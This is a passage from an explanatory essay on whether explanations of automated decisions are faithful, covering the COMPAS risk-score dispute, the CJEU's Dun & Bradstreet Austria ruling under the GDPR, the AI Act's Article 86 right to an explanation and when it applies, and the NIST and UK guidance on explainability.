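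Their own account of COMPAS is also uncertain. They had no data on the 12 questions about work and education or the 10 about substance abuse, and they acknowledge that only the tool's designers could verify their hypotheses. Criminal history explained surprisingly little of the scores, so COMPAS may rely heavily on answers they didn't have, such as how hard a defendant finds it to get a job above the minimum wage. Those answers could disadvantage Black defendants even though defendants aren't asked about race.

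ProPublica also had evidence besides the regression. Its journalists found that COMPAS was twice as likely to misclassify Black defendants as being at higher risk of violent reoffending as it was white defendants. That finding comes from comparing the scores with what defendants later did, so it doesn't depend on any assumption about how COMPAS handles age. Rudin and colleagues reply that a model using only age would be just as unfair by ProPublica's definition. The unequal errors are real, but they don't show which factors produced them.

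Secrecy also makes mistakes in individual cases hard to find. Rudin and colleagues found a defendant with 22 arrests and 40 charges who had the lowest possible violence score. Someone may have entered the wrong data, or the formula may give those facts little weight. An explanation that listed each input and its contribution to the score could show which of these happened.

### The EU's right to an explanation

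A dispute over a phone contract led to a much stronger legal demand for faithful explanations. A mobile operator in Austria refused a customer, called CK in the court papers, a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her not creditworthy in an automated assessment. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people in this position to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

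The agency told CK that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". But the score it sent her indicated very good credit, the opposite of the assessment that had lost her the contract. This simple weighted explanation therefore didn't appear to describe the decision at all.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's highest court, the CJEU, held that a person is entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The agency therefore had to explain how it had reached its actual result and why that result differed from the one it had given CK. A complex formula or a detailed list of every step would not be enough, because most people couldn't understand it. On this reading, the GDPR requires an explanation to be both faithful and intelligible.

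The court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data about her would have changed the result. Such an explanation meets the second standard of faithfulness because it predicts the effect of an intervention, and it doesn't require the agency to reveal its internal steps. But the agency could choose which changes to report, as Bordt and colleagues warned that banks could.

Checking the explanation is harder. An expert appointed by the Austrian court had recommended giving CK the formula, her value for each factor, and a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the surrounding year, so that she could verify the agency's account. The CJEU didn't require that list. If a company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law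 that generally denied access whenever trade secrets were at risk was incompatible with this case-by-case approach. In practice, a regulator or judge may be the only outsider able to check whether an explanation is faithful.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR right in CK's case covers decisions based solely on automated processing. *Article 86* of the EU's AI Act adds a right that can also apply when a person makes the final decision using an AI system's output. The person affected can ask the organisation using the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and applies only where other EU law doesn't already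 provide it.

Article 86 doesn't expressly require accuracy. Its wording is mainly about whether people can understand the explanation, although a false account of the system's role would hardly be meaningful. The CJEU read "meaningful information" in the GDPR as information about what actually happened, and it could read Article 86 the same way. Even then, a bank could accurately describe the system's role, for example by saying that a loan officer relied on its risk score, without explaining what produced the score.

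This right, set out in Article 86, formally applies from 2 August 2026, the AI Act's general application date. The Digital Omnibus, the package of amendments that the EU adopted in July 2026, kept that date but postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). For systems listed in Annex III, those rules apply from 2 December 2027. Systems used to assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*.

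Without a classification, Article 86 has nothing to apply to. The European Commission's *Omnibus VII* (2025), a presentation on the original proposal, therefore concluded that the article might already apply but would have no practical effect yet. This reasoning still seems to hold, because the final amendments postponed the same part of the Act. A loan applicant probably cannot use Article 86 before December 2027.

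The amended Act applies to users of high-risk systems that were on the market before the new date only if the design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, someone refused a loan in 2029 on the basis of an unchanged older system would have no right under Article 86. The exemption also covers new copies of an existing model. But systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The GDPR right doesn't depend on these dates, so someone in CK's position can use it now.

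### Accuracy as a separate requirement

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) separates the two requirements that the CJEU combined. Under its voluntary guidance, *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), an explanation is meaningful if its intended audience can understand it, and accurate if it correctly reflects the reason for the output or the system's process. NIST distinguishes the accuracy of an explanation from the accuracy of the decision.

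By these principles, the statement about equal weighting was easy to understand, but it was inaccurate if it didn't describe how CK was actually assessed. The full formula would have been accurate, but most customers wouldn't have found it meaningful. Under NIST's wording, an explanation can give either the reason for an output or the process behind it, so it could qualify without matching the model's internal steps. The guidance sets no minimum accuracy or standard test for it.

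In the UK, the Information Commissioner's Office and the Alan Turing Institute published non-binding guidance, *Explaining Decisions Made with AI* (2020). It describes several kinds of explanation, including a "rationale explanation" that gives people the reasons for a decision in accessible, non-technical language. It addresses faithfulness mainly by advising developers to consider the risks before using a black-box model and to add tools such as LIME or SHAP, whose limitations it also discusses. An organisation could follow that advice and still give an applicant the wrong reasons, so it would also need to test the tool on its own model.
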